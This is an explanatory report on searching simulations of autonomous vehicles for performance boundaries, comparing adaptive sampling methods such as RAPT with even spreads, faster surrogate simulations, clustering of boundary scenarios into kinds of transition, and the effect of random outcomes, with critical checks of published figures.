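These figures are rough because a boundary with many folds has more surface to cover, and a real search also has to find the boundary. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes an idealised search, devised by Castro, that gives an idea of how many runs finding it takes. The method assumes that every line parallel to one chosen axis crosses the boundary exactly once. It divides the ranges of the other parameters into cells and looks for the crossing along one such line in each cell. If a scenario always gives the same result, repeated halving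 finds a crossing to within 0.1 in four runs. With two parameters and ten cells, that makes 40 runs, compared with 100 for the grid. Finding the boundary to within 0.01 takes seven runs on each of 100 lines, or 700 runs, compared with 10,000 for the grid.

Finding the boundary therefore adds fairly few runs when the tester wants a fine map. But the assumption that each line crosses the boundary at most once rules out a failure region surrounded by success. Castro's method also extrapolates from each crossing to the rest of its cell, which works if the boundary is smooth. Extrapolation is less useful for RAPT, whose users want pairs of scenarios that the simulator has run.

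### Tests on functions with known boundaries

To measure the saving in practice, a tester needs a system whose boundaries are already known. Mullins and colleagues used artificial functions for this, with three measures:

- Precision is the share of runs within 5 per cent of a known boundary.
- Coverage is the share of the known boundary that has a run within 1 per cent of it.
- Convergence is the number of runs needed to reach 90 per cent coverage.

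Mullins later compared four methods on three functions. One has two inputs and a continuous score with peaks, plateaus and cliffs. The other two, with two and three inputs, divide the space into regions with five different labels, like performance modes. The numbers of runs to convergence were:

| Function | Sobol design (even spread) | LOLA-Voronoi | RAPT with a Gaussian process | RAPT with the neighbour rule |
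|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous score, 2 inputs | 800 | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Five modes, 2 inputs | 1,100 | 960 | 600 | 500 |
| Five modes, 3 inputs | 26,200 | No figure | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The neighbour rule needed less than half as many runs as the Sobol design on the functions with distinct modes, but saved only an eighth on the continuous one. Adding a third input multiplied the number of runs by about 24 for both methods, so the saving stayed at a factor of about 2.2, as the geometry would suggest. Mullins and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their search doesn't avoid this exponential growth.

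A factor of 2.2 is also far below the theoretical limit, because most of the runs still missed the boundary. After 3,000 runs on the three-input function, the neighbour rule had 12.2 per cent precision and 4.7 per cent coverage, compared with 3.5 per cent precision and 1.3 per cent coverage for the Sobol design. On the two-input functions, precision fell once coverage reached 100 per cent, because the search had filled in the boundaries and moved on to emptier areas. A late drop in precision is therefore not necessarily a bad sign.

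For three of the four methods, Mullins gives nearly the same precision and coverage on both two-input functions. The neighbour rule, for instance, has a precision of 19.2 per cent and a coverage of 59.2 per cent on each. The even spread should have similar coverage on any boundary, but the adaptive searches are very unlikely to match so closely on two very different functions. This is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which function the figures belong to.

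The convergence figures don't fit the stated definition either. The neighbour rule reportedly passed 90 per cent coverage after 500 runs on the two-input function with five modes, yet its coverage after 1,000 runs is 59.2 per cent. A copying error could explain that, but the three-input figures have the same problem. With a limit of 1 per cent, each run covers a ball of radius 0.01, and 26,200 balls fill at most 11 per cent of the cube, so that many evenly spread runs could not have covered 90 per cent of the boundary. A limit of between 2 and 3 per cent would fit much better. If all the methods used the same limit, the comparison between them still holds, but the maps are coarser than the definition implies.

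The geometry also helps to explain Mullins's test with useless parameters, in which the basic neighbour rule lost most of its advantage and the scaled version kept most of it. A Sobol design does no worse when useless parameters are added, because its runs remain evenly spread over the three parameters that matter. With ten useless parameters added, 10,000 runs are about 0.5 apart even on a regular grid, so the basic rule's neighbours were too far away to be a useful guide. The scaled version was in effect still searching three dimensions. The number of parameters that matter therefore limits the saving, provided the search can identify them.

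### Eighteen parameters

Mullins ran the 18-parameter underwater mission with both the scaled neighbour rule and a Sobol design, submitting a million scenarios for each. The neighbour rule produced 883,000 valid runs and the Sobol design 850,000. Nobody knows where this mission's true boundaries are, so Mullins could not measure coverage or precision and instead compared how the runs were distributed and how close they came to a change of mode.

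The adaptive search put fewer runs in the most common mode, safety success only, and more in the two rare modes where the vehicle completes its mission. The share of samples on the most common boundary, between safety success only and total failure, fell by 20 per cent, while the share on each of the other five boundaries rose by at least 50 per cent. The average distance from a run to the nearest boundary fell by about 10 per cent, and the scenarios in a boundary pair were 4 to 8 per cent closer together.

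Mullins concedes that 10 per cent may not seem significant, but argues that it matters in eighteen dimensions because even a distance of 0.01 represents 457 metres of obstacle position. However, an 8 per cent improvement would only reduce those 457 metres to 420, which would hardly help an engineer see what caused the transition.

The gain looks better when measured in runs saved. If all eighteen parameters mattered equally, evenly spread sampling would need about 2.1 times as many runs to bring its scenarios 4 per cent closer together, and about 4.5 times as many for 8 per cent. If only six mattered, it would need about 1.3 and 1.6 times as many, respectively. The search may therefore have saved hundreds of thousands of simulations, or even millions, while producing pairs that look much the same to an engineer. Even a perfect search on all eighteen parameters would have improved the spacing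 by only about 4 per cent, so there is little reason to blame the selection rule for the small improvement.

The extra samples on rare boundaries are probably the more valuable result. An engineer investigating why the vehicle occasionally changes from total success to total failure has at least 50% more examples to choose from, and a better chance of finding a pair that differs in only a few important parameters.

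### When an even spread does better

Adaptive sampling can also do worse than an even spread. In October 2026, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso of ETH Zürich published *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, which tests several methods on problems where the result jumps. Their own method uses a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a smooth function f to the runs. The sign of f gives the predicted class of a scenario, and the estimated boundary is where f equals zero. The method works as follows:

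1. The program simulates a small, evenly spread set of scenarios and fits the classifier.
2. It treats (β/2)f² as the height of a landscape, where β is a constant. The estimated boundary is the floor of a valley.
3. It simulates imaginary particles that slide along this valley, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their momentum carries them a long way along the boundary, while the valley sides keep them close to it.
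4. From about 2,000 points on their paths, it picks five or ten that are far from one another and from earlier runs.
5. It simulates these scenarios, refits the classifier and returns to step 2.

RAPT picks from candidates scattered over the whole testing space, and few of them fall near a boundary when there are many parameters. The method described here generates all its candidates near the estimated boundary. This took about a minute in total for a search of 200 runs, so the method suits simulations that take at least tens of seconds each.

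Betti and colleagues first tested the methods on three boundaries in a square, shaped like one, two and four waves. For comparison, they used evenly spread runs (which they call random sampling). They also tried margin sampling, which picks the candidates closest to the estimated boundary, and cluster sampling, which groups the candidates near it and picks the centre of each group.

On the single wave, all the adaptive methods classified the square well within 100 runs. On two waves, margin and cluster sampling missed stretches of the boundary and traced it less well than the even spread did. On four waves, the even spread was the best method in the early stages, but Betti and colleagues' own method overtook it with more data. The searches started with only ten runs, which were too few to reveal four waves, and a search based on a badly wrong estimate adds runs in the wrong places. Betti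 and colleagues suggest starting with more evenly spread runs if the tester expects a complicated boundary.

The ranking also depended on how they measured success. The F1 score compares areas:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

On a map of failures, TP is the area correctly marked as failure, FP is the area wrongly marked as failure, and FN is the failure area the map misses. A perfect map scores 1. The Hausdorff distance is the farthest that any point on either the true or the estimated boundary lies from the other boundary, so one badly estimated stretch is enough to make it large.

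Suppose failures fill half of a square with sides of length 1. The following two maps have different faults:

| Fault in the map | F1 score | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| The whole boundary is 0.02 out of place, so the failure region is too small | 0.980 | 0.02 |
| The map misses a strip of failure 0.02 wide that juts 0.3 into the success region | 0.994 | 0.30 |

The second map has the higher F1 score because the strip has a tiny area. A tester about to launch a vehicle would probably prefer the first map, which is slightly wrong everywhere but has no unmarked failures far from the line. In the four-wave test, cluster sampling had a good F1 score early on but a poor Hausdorff distance throughout. However, the Hausdorff distance requires knowing the true boundary, and even on artificial functions Betti and colleagues could compute it reliably only up to four dimensions.

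The study also used three simulators with abrupt outcomes: a ball that rolls over two hollows and comes to rest in one of them, a genetic circuit that settles into one of two states, and a dam break. The straddle rule with a Gaussian process did well at first on the rolling ball but never reached an F1 score of 0.97. On the genetic circuit, it never reached 0.95 from any starting set, while the new method sometimes reached 0.99 within 250 runs. This supports comparing labels, as RAPT does, instead of fitting a smooth score, although the study did not include RAPT's neighbour rule.

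The new method refines parts of the boundary that the first runs found, and Betti and colleagues see no obvious reason why it would find a separate part. This is an important weakness in a search tool, and it makes the method's efficiency figures a poor guide to how many runs it would need to find an isolated failure region.

Results were also mixed in *ELMO* (2026), a study of stability in fusion plasmas. Choosing training simulations by the surrogate's uncertainty generally beat random selection at intermediate sample sizes, but not consistently over the whole range. The goal was accurate prediction, so the result applies only indirectly to mapping boundaries.

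Another way to measure success is to count the failures found. In *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated car while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. For the same number of runs, their adaptive method found more critical scenarios than random or evenly spread sampling. Evenly spread sampling covered the space very well but was slow to find critical scenarios. The adaptive method treats each run as if it also tested the scenarios in a small sphere around it. When the researchers made the spheres smaller around critical scenarios, the method found more of these scenarios but took longer to cover the space. A count of failures is misleading for boundary mapping because it also counts runs deep inside a failure region as successes.

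### Replacing the software with a faster copy

If a search still needs too many runs, the tester can try to make each run faster. Mullins trained a neural network to imitate the underwater vehicle's decision-making software so that it could replace the software in the simulator. The mission was the simple one with a waypoint and a recovery point, and its seven parameters were the positions of three obstacles and the starting battery charge. At each moment, the network receives the battery level, the relative positions of the two points and a ring of sonar readings, and returns a speed and a heading.

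Training the network to reproduce the real software's recorded decisions worked badly. The network ended in the same performance mode as the real software in only 6 per cent of scenarios, even though it got at least 97.5 per cent of individual decisions right. Most of a mission is spent travelling in a straight line, so a network can predict nearly every decision without learning when to turn. Once it makes a mistake, the vehicle also reaches positions that never appear in the recordings, where further mistakes are more likely.

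An existing method called DAgger addresses this by letting the network steer during training:

1. The real software steers through five scenarios, and the network trains on its decisions.
2. The network steers through five new scenarios.
3. The program works out what the real software would have done in each situation the network reached.
4. It adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the network and returns to step 2.

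Mullins repeated this 50 times, using 250 scenarios. In a variant called Q-DAgger, the program keeps only the situations where the network's predictions were worst, which gives turns more weight than straight stretches.

| | Recordings only | DAgger | Q-DAgger, discarding half the data | Q-DAgger, discarding three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same performance mode as the real software | 6% | 85% | 84% | 81% |
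| Average distance from the real path | 525 m | 70 m | 61 m | 87 m |
| Training time | 6 h 12 min | 7 h 41 min | 2 h 32 min | 2 h 12 min |

The network was about 116 times as fast as the vehicle's software, taking 0.0042 seconds for 100 decisions instead of 0.487. Some of this difference may be due to the implementation, since the network ran on a graphics processor and the vehicle's software was written in Matlab. A whole run would speed up by less, because the simulator still has to compute the vehicle's motion and sonar readings. If decisions took up 90 per cent of a run's time, a network that made them instantly would make the run only ten times as fast.

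Mullins then used 5,000 evenly spread scenarios to compare the boundaries of the network that discarded half the data with those of the real software. The two shared 86.8 per cent of their boundary regions, and 95 per cent of the network's wrong outcomes were near a boundary. Mullins concludes that 250 training scenarios were enough to locate boundaries that had previously taken 6,000 simulations with the real software.

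That would be a 24-fold saving, but the map is less accurate near boundaries, which is where the tester is looking for scenarios. Errors cluster there because a slight change of path is enough to change the outcome. The network's overall error rate was 16 per cent, but if 40 per cent of the testing space counted as near a boundary, the network would be wrong about 38 per cent of the time there. The comparison was also coarse, since 5,000 runs spread over seven parameters are about 0.3 apart. It shows that the boundaries are in roughly the same places, but not that any individual close pair is correct.

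The network was least accurate at predicting when the vehicle would abandon its task and return home, and the vehicle collided slightly more often with the network than with the real software. The network could also miss a rare fault that never appeared during training, and it would need retraining for a new version of the software. The safest use is probably to search with the network and then rerun the most interesting pairs with the real software. Mullins similarly suggests using the distance to a boundary to decide where the real software needs more runs.

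Reducing the computation needed for each run allows more runs, but, as with choosing runs better, this helps less as the number of parameters grows. A hundred times as many runs would roughly halve the spacing between samples with seven parameters, but reduce it by less than a quarter with eighteen.

### Using a simpler simulation

Testers can also simplify the simulation around the software. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) keeps only the parts of a drone's software and physics that affect one safety property. A run took less than half a second, compared with more than 24 seconds in the full simulation. The speed-up is attractive for a tester with a specific fault in mind, but a model built for one property is unlikely to show changes in anything else.

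*DreamTest* (2026) uses the log from an agent's training to learn a model of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. It then tries scenarios in that model to choose which ones to run in the real simulator. On three tasks, its best version found 29, 22 and 79 per cent more new kinds of failure than the strongest alternative.

Another option is to run some scenarios in a fast, simple simulator and others in a slow, realistic one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to choose between them. It first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains the classifier to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. During the search, a scenario goes to the fast simulator only if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence. Otherwise it goes to the slow one, because missing a failure is worse than using the slow simulator unnecessarily.

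In tests on two driving systems in three traffic situations, a classifier chose between a fast and a slow simulator. In the same amount of time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the slow simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer slow simulations. It also found 1.6 times as many as a search that used a surrogate model. Choosing at random did not give the same benefit, so the classifier's predictions mattered. The fast simulator was only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the slow one, which limits how much any such scheme can save.

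The saving would probably be smaller for boundary mapping. Sorokin and colleagues benefit because many scenarios in their search are clearly safe, and both simulators produce the same result for those. Close to a boundary, a small difference in how the simulators model braking or sensing can change the result, so a good boundary search would send many more of its scenarios to the slow simulator.

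## How are boundary scenarios sorted into distinct kinds of transition?

RAPT sorts finished runs by outcome and then by their location in the testing space. It also pairs neighbouring scenarios that had different outcomes. Without this sorting, watching 100,000 runs for a minute each would take an engineer about 42 working weeks.

Nobody knows beforehand how many performance modes a vehicle has, and a mode can occupy a region of any shape. Mullins therefore could not use common sorting methods such as k-means, which requires the number of groups in advance.

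### Grouping runs by outcome

If all the scores are yes or no, each combination of scores is a performance mode. Continuous scores have no predefined classes, so RAPT uses mean-shift clustering, which finds values that the scores cluster around. Starting from each run's score, the algorithm averages all the scores within a chosen radius, moves to that average, and repeats until it stops moving. Runs that end at the same value form a group.

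Suppose seven runs came within 10, 20, 40, 60, 200, 210 and 220 metres of a survey area, and the radius is 40 metres. Starting from 10, the algorithm averages 10, 20 and 40 and moves to 23.3. The run at 60 metres is now within the radius, so the next average is 32.5, where the algorithm stops. It also ends at 32.5 if it starts from 20, 40 or 60, and at 210 if it starts from any of the other three runs. The first group might be runs in which the vehicle narrowly missed the area, and the second might be runs in which it turned back early.

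A radius of 15 metres would split the same runs into four groups, and a radius of 200 metres would put them all in one group. The engineer therefore has to decide how different two results must be to count as separate modes.

### Splitting a mode into regions

The same outcome can occur in unconnected parts of the testing space. For example, a vehicle might collide when an obstacle blocks its way out and also when one blocks its way home. RAPT separates these regions with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of runs:

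1. The algorithm counts the runs within the radius of each run, including the run itself. If there are at least the minimum number, it marks that run as a core run.
2. It joins core runs that are within the radius of each other into one group.
3. It adds any other run that is within the radius of a core run to that run's group.
4. It labels the remaining runs as noise.

Suppose only an obstacle's position varies, and eight runs end in collisions at positions 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.50, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. The settings have a large effect on the result:

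| Radius | Minimum runs | Groups | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.10–0.16 and 0.80–0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 4 | None | All eight runs |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.50 and 0.80–0.84 |
| 0.35 | 3 | All eight runs together | None |

The collision at 0.50 is worth examining even when DBSCAN labels it as noise, because it might be the only run that landed in a small failure region.

In the 18-parameter underwater mission, Mullins set DBSCAN's radius to 0.2 and its minimum to 20 runs. These settings can work only because RAPT first shrinks the ranges of the parameters that matter less. If all eighteen kept their full range, probably none of the 850,000 evenly spread runs would have another run within 0.2, and DBSCAN would label every run as noise. The groups therefore depend on each parameter's estimated importance as well as on the two settings.

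### Pairing scenarios across a boundary

RAPT next takes each scenario in a region, finds its nearest neighbour in a region with a different mode, and keeps the pair if the two are close enough. This basic version can keep several pairs that show the same transition, because it doesn't require each scenario to be the other's nearest neighbour. Suppose the vehicle avoids a collision with an obstacle at 0.79 and collides at 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. All three collisions have the run at 0.79 as their nearest success, so they form three pairs. A later version, which Mullins wrote for lower-level scores, keeps only the pair at 0.79 and 0.80.

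No fixed distance works well as a cut-off when there are many parameters, so RAPT can use a percentile of the pair distances instead. Mullins's dissertation sets the cut-off at the 20th percentile where it describes the method, but at the 80th in the 18-parameter study. For a boundary with 10,000 candidate pairs, the 20th percentile would keep the closest 2,000 and the 80th the closest 8,000. The two could be the same cut-off if the 80th is counted from the widest pair, but the dissertation doesn't explain the difference.

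A percentile cutoff also keeps the same share of pairs however far apart they are. Even if two modes share no boundary, the program lists their closest pairs as one. An engineer should therefore check the actual distances before assuming that the two scenarios in a pair differ only slightly.

### Two methods compared on known boundaries

In 2017, Mullins and colleagues compared this procedure with a simpler one, gradient filtering, which keeps the tenth of the runs where the score changes most steeply and uses DBSCAN to group them directly into boundaries. This simpler method shows an engineer where performance changes but doesn't identify the performance modes on either side.

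They tested both methods on evenly spread runs from three artificial functions, with 5,000 runs for each two-input function and 15,000 for the three-input one. Precision here is the share of the runs a method marked as boundary cases that were near a boundary, and recall is the share of runs near a boundary that the method marked.

| Function | Gradient filtering: precision | Gradient filtering: recall | Mean shift: precision | Mean shift: recall |
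|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous score, 2 inputs | 75.6% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Distinct modes, 2 inputs | 96.6% | 33.4% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Distinct modes, 3 inputs | 83.8% | 89.2% | 100% | 60.5% |

Mullins and colleagues conclude that mean shift has better precision and recall than gradient filtering when the outcomes are distinct modes. This is true with two inputs, but with three, mean shift missed about 40 per cent of the boundary runs, while gradient filtering missed 11 per cent.

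Gradient filtering has low recall in the second row largely because its cut-off kept at most 500 of the 5,000 runs. Judging by the figures, about 1,450 runs were near a boundary, so its recall could not have been much above 35 per cent. On the continuous function, half the runs that mean shift marked were not near a true boundary, probably because it has to divide a gradual slope somewhere and may not divide it at the steepest point, where the team had placed the true boundary.

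The test measured whether each method could recognise runs near a boundary, but not whether it sorted them into the right kinds. It also used far fewer parameters than a realistic mission would involve.

### Working down the score tree

Overall success and failure are too broad to separate many behaviours, so the team developed *sub-clustering*. The program first groups runs by the scores at the top of the score tree. It then splits each group using the scores one level down, and continues until it reaches the bottom or can't split a group further. At each level it also finds the boundary pairs between the new groups.

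The engineer can then ask for the boundary of any score in the tree. Suppose a mission succeeds only if the vehicle completes two tasks:

| Group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Success |
| B | Yes | No | Failure |
| C | No | Yes | Failure |
| D | No | No | Failure |

The first pass separates A from the rest, and the second separates B, C and D from one another. To rebuild the boundary for task 1, the program merges A with B and C with D, then collects the stored pairs that have one scenario in each merged group. This excludes pairs that join A to B, because only task 2 changes between them.

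The rebuilt boundary can have gaps because the program's first pass pairs a successful run with its nearest failure, regardless of which task failed. If that failure is in B, the program may never pair the successful run with a slightly more distant failure in C, even though that pair would show a change in task 1's outcome.

Sub-clustering is much faster than the original method because each pass compares runs only within one parent group. For example, splitting 100,000 runs into four equal groups cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter. In 2019, Mullins and colleagues reported that sub-clustering took about 20 seconds for 863,000 underwater runs and 66 measurements, while the original method took about two hours. They call this a 200-fold improvement, although those rounded times give a factor of 360. Simulating the runs takes much longer than two hours, but when clustering takes only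 20 seconds, an engineer can change a threshold and quickly see the new groups.

Continuous measurements can reveal a decision that isn't visible in the top-level scores. Mullins and colleagues used them to find a pair of scenarios in which the vehicle decides to head for the recovery point at different times.

### What an engineer can learn from a pair

RAPT displays the two routes side by side, with a chart of how much each parameter differs and how important it is. In one pair from the 18-parameter mission, the outcome changes from total success to total failure. The vehicle follows the same route in both scenarios until it reaches one of the long barriers, where it finds a way round in one scenario and gets stuck in the other.

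The software steers as if waypoints attract the vehicle and obstacles repel it. At some positions the attraction and repulsion cancel out, and the vehicle can't make progress. Engineers have long known about this weakness, but this pair of scenarios shows a specific approach angle and arrangement of obstacles that trigger it. A developer can try to fix the problem, and a test planner can avoid the arrangement if they might lose the vehicle.

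The pair in which one scenario has a shorter transmission window is harder to interpret because the no-go area also differs in location. The vehicle hardly interacts with this area in the run with the longer window, but crosses it on the way home in the run with the shorter one. The window's timing probably explains the different outcomes, as Mullins concludes, but rerunning one scenario with only the window changed would test this directly.

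### Do the groups correspond to causes?

The two pairs belong to different kinds of transition, one between total success and total failure and the other between safety success only and mission success only. But Mullins notes that both show the same steering weakness, in which the vehicle gets stuck behind obstacles. Assigning each kind of transition to a different engineer could therefore leave two people looking for the same fault.

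Using more scores can create more duplicates. Sub-clustering divided 853,000 underwater runs into 153 types, but when the team chose boundaries for the live trials, most of those left over were variations on the same behaviours, such as visiting the mission areas in a different order. Similarly, a vehicle that has three areas to visit and turns back when its battery runs low may complete none, one, two or all three, so a single rule in the software produces four groups of results.

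A group can also combine several causes. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the position of a vehicle cutting in ahead of it. One set of 300 runs had nine collisions. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues classify the other five as failures of the planner. A yes-or-no collision score would put all nine in the same mode, and DBSCAN would separate them only if they lay in different parts of the testing space.

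Black-box testing can't fully solve this problem, because different decisions inside the software can have the same visible result. Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell from outside whether the vehicle has started a new behaviour. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes failures at the level of whole scenarios as "many to one", and suggests that tracing causes through the software's modules could separate them. If testers have logs showing which part of the software was in control at each moment, adding these to the scores would probably help more than another clustering algorithm, but testers of proprietary software may not have them.

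### Grouping by path, events or rules

Testers can also group runs by what happened during them. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 truck collisions by the sequence of position errors that led to each one. They used principal component analysis to summarise each sequence with a few numbers, then found three clusters. They reconstructed a typical sequence of errors from each cluster and replayed it. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the team tried.

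Replaying a typical sequence from a cluster is a useful check, because a sequence that caused no collision would cast doubt on the cluster. But a collision doesn't prove that the three clusters have three causes. The search program that generated these errors had learned to cause a collision in about 95 per cent of its runs, so typical sequences from a different grouping might have caused collisions too. A typical sequence can also include irrelevant details, as when the program first pushed the estimate to the right, although only an error to the left was needed to cause the crash.

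*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) describes each simulated car crash as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and groups similar sequences. This reduced about 200 crashes to about 12 patterns for each of two driving programs. Grouping by events ignores some detail, so two cut-ins with different speeds and paths can belong to the same pattern. *Dynasto* also discards crashes in which the other car left too little room to react, so the engineer spends less time on crashes that aren't the software's fault. However, a car might crash after a cut-in because it brakes too late or because it swerves, and the other car's actions could look the same in both cases.

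Collision type is an even broader way to sort scenarios. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorted 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers. Some groups, such as rear-end collisions, describe what happened, while others, such as poor visibility, are closer to explaining why, so a rear-end collision in fog could reasonably belong to either.

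Broad groups are enough if the tester only wants variety. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) sorts crash records into 20 clusters by scenario type and written description, then uses the clusters to pick a varied set of crashes to simulate. Two clusters may share a cause, but that doesn't matter much for this purpose.

An explanatory rule gives an engineer a more specific claim to test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends using decision trees to find the conditions under which failures occur in one simulator but not another. For the underwater vehicle, such a rule might be "fails when the window is shorter than 40 minutes and the battery is below 16 per cent". The engineer can run new scenarios just inside and outside those limits to check the rule. RAPT already fits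 classification trees to estimate importance, so extracting rules from them would take little extra work. However, a rule describes only the conditions for failure, so one rule could cover two different software faults.

Engineers can also group the boundary pairs themselves. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) does this for small programs, such as one that processes dates. It first separates pairs by whether each side gives a valid result or an error, then clusters similar pairs, because finding many versions of the same boundary doesn't necessarily reveal new behaviour. For RAPT, an engineer could group pairs by which parameter changed most. This might bring together pairs in distant parts of the testing space that all depend on the transmission window.

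### Searching for different kinds from the start

RAPT forms its detailed groups after the search, but a *quality-diversity* search uses groups to choose which scenarios to run. The tester first defines a grid of behaviours, such as the vehicle's speed and how far it strayed from its route. The program keeps the scenario closest to failure in each cell and alters these scenarios to try to fill empty cells. It is therefore less likely to use all its runs on one type of crash, but it doesn't target differences that the grid doesn't measure.

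*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five search methods, including a quality-diversity method. It tested programs that had learned by trial and error to control a simulated car, a walking robot or a self-driving vehicle. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but their variety was limited. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles previous ones, found more varied crashes. Random testing did better than many of the specialised methods on simple tasks.

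Kang and colleagues also retrained the programs on the crashes, and methods designed for diversity produced the largest improvements in robustness. This is indirect evidence that varied crashes expose a wider range of weaknesses, although it doesn't show that each group of crashes has its own cause.

### Testing groups against known causes

The best way to test whether groups of failures match causes is to create failures with known causes. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* for image-processing neural networks used for tasks such as detecting a drowsy driver. They introduced problems such as poor lighting or a badly set camera, then tried 99 combinations of methods for grouping the images that the networks got wrong.

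In the groups from the best combinations, an average of 94.3 per cent of the images shared the same cause of failure, and the groups covered 96.7 per cent of the causes. The results held even when a cause accounted for less than a tenth of the failures. The best combination applied DBSCAN to visual features extracted by another neural network rather than to test settings.

These results are encouraging, but they probably don't transfer directly to RAPT. Poor lighting is visible in an image, so images with that problem tend to look alike. But an underwater vehicle may turn back because of a calculation that the scenario's parameters don't directly show. Attaoui and colleagues also tested the networks separately and left complete systems for later work.

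Mullins tested sub-clustering on an artificial system with known groups, but those groups came from the scores. The test could show that the algorithm divides runs correctly by score, but not that the scores separate different faults. A more informative test would be to plant several faults in the vehicle's software, run the search, and count how many groups contain failures from more than one fault.

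Engineers still have to work out what each group has in common. In an earlier study by Attaoui's team, people could identify a group's cause from five random images. If five pairs were also enough for each of RAPT's 153 types, an engineer would inspect 765 pairs, which is a lot but far fewer than 853,000 runs. However, boundary pairs may take longer to understand than images because the engineer has to follow two whole missions.

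More simulation could reduce this work. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes an existing tool, ROCAS, that narrows down the causes of driving accidents by rerunning a scenario with changes to the software and the physical conditions. For a boundary pair, a tester could start with the failed scenario and replace one parameter at a time with its value from the successful one. This would take one run for each of the 18 parameters, or about 14,000 runs for all 765 pairs, less than 2 per cent of the original search. If changing the transmission window alone reversed the outcome in two groups, the engineer would have good reason to investigate them together.

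These reruns can identify what triggers a failure, but finding the fault in the code may take more work. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, which found that failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file.

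## What if the same scenario sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails?

A boundary pair is good evidence only if each of its scenarios would give the same result if run again. RAPT's early studies met this condition because, as Mullins and colleagues explain, both the vehicle's software and the simulation were deterministic. A real underwater vehicle is less predictable. Currents push it off course, its estimate of its own position drifts, and some planning software makes random choices. Once a simulator includes these effects, a scenario has a probability of success instead of a fixed result.

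### From a line to a band

Mullins gives the example of a vehicle that has to place a sensor within 50 metres of a target. Stronger currents increase the average placement error, but the error also varies from run to run. As the current rises from 3 to 7 metres per second, the probability of failure rises from 0 to 1. Mullins calls this a "fuzzy" boundary.

The width of the band depends on how noisy the measurement is and how quickly its average changes. Suppose a vehicle's clearance from a no-go area follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the vehicle fails if the clearance drops below zero. Then

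P(fail) = Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 20 metres, the probability of failure is 98 per cent at a mean clearance of −40 metres, 50 per cent at zero and 2 per cent at 40 metres. If shifting the no-go area by one metre changes the mean clearance by one metre, the band between 98 and 2 per cent is 80 metres wide. If the same shift changes the mean clearance by only 25 centimetres, the band is 320 metres wide. But if the software switches to another route and the mean clearance jumps from −50 to 200 metres, the boundary stays sharp despite the noise.

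RAPT's neighbour rule can still find the band where the same scenario sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because it looks for neighbouring runs with different outcomes. The variance of a yes-or-no score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure. It peaks at 0.25 in the middle of the band, where p = 0.5, and falls to zero on either side.

Mullins tested this on the artificial function with two inputs and five modes. Near a boundary, the function returned a wrong mode with a probability of

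0.5 × e^(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance to the boundary. (The dissertation prints σ instead of σ² but describes σ as a standard deviation, so the square is presumably what Mullins meant.) At a distance of 0.2, this gives a 7 per cent chance of a wrong mode when σ is 0.1, and 42 per cent when σ is 0.35.

The adaptive search sampled the right areas and traced tighter boundaries than evenly spread runs did, but its advantage shrank as the bands widened. At a standard deviation of about 0.35, the bands overlapped across the whole space and the search spread its runs evenly. Mullins and colleagues consider this appropriate because the results no longer contain enough information to guide the search. A tester therefore loses little by trying the adaptive search on a very noisy system, although neither method would produce a useful map.

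### A constant chance of failure everywhere

Random failures that can happen anywhere cause more trouble. For example, a component might fail in one mission out of twenty, wherever the obstacles are. A single failure among successes looks like the edge of a failure region, so the search adds more runs there.

Even a small error rate can make the neighbour rule unreliable. Suppose each run has a 5 per cent chance of a wrong result and the rule compares five neighbours. Deep inside a region of success, the five will disagree about 23 per cent of the time, or 41 per cent if the error rate is 10 per cent. One odd result among five gives an unalikeability of 0.4, compared with a maximum of 0.6 on a real boundary between two modes, so it is hard to distinguish an error from a boundary using this rule.

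This probably explains why the search's performance fell steeply in Mullins's second test as the error rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent. The search still beat an even spread at high error rates, but the test function had only two inputs. With eighteen parameters, the adaptive search improved the spacing only slightly even without noise, and false alarms could easily cancel out that improvement.

Rerunning the scenario is an easy way to check an odd result. A scenario in a real pocket of failure will usually fail again, while one that failed because of a 5 per cent chance that applies everywhere will fail again only one time in twenty. The search doesn't make this check, and Mullins acknowledges that it treats any area of high variance as a boundary, whatever the cause.

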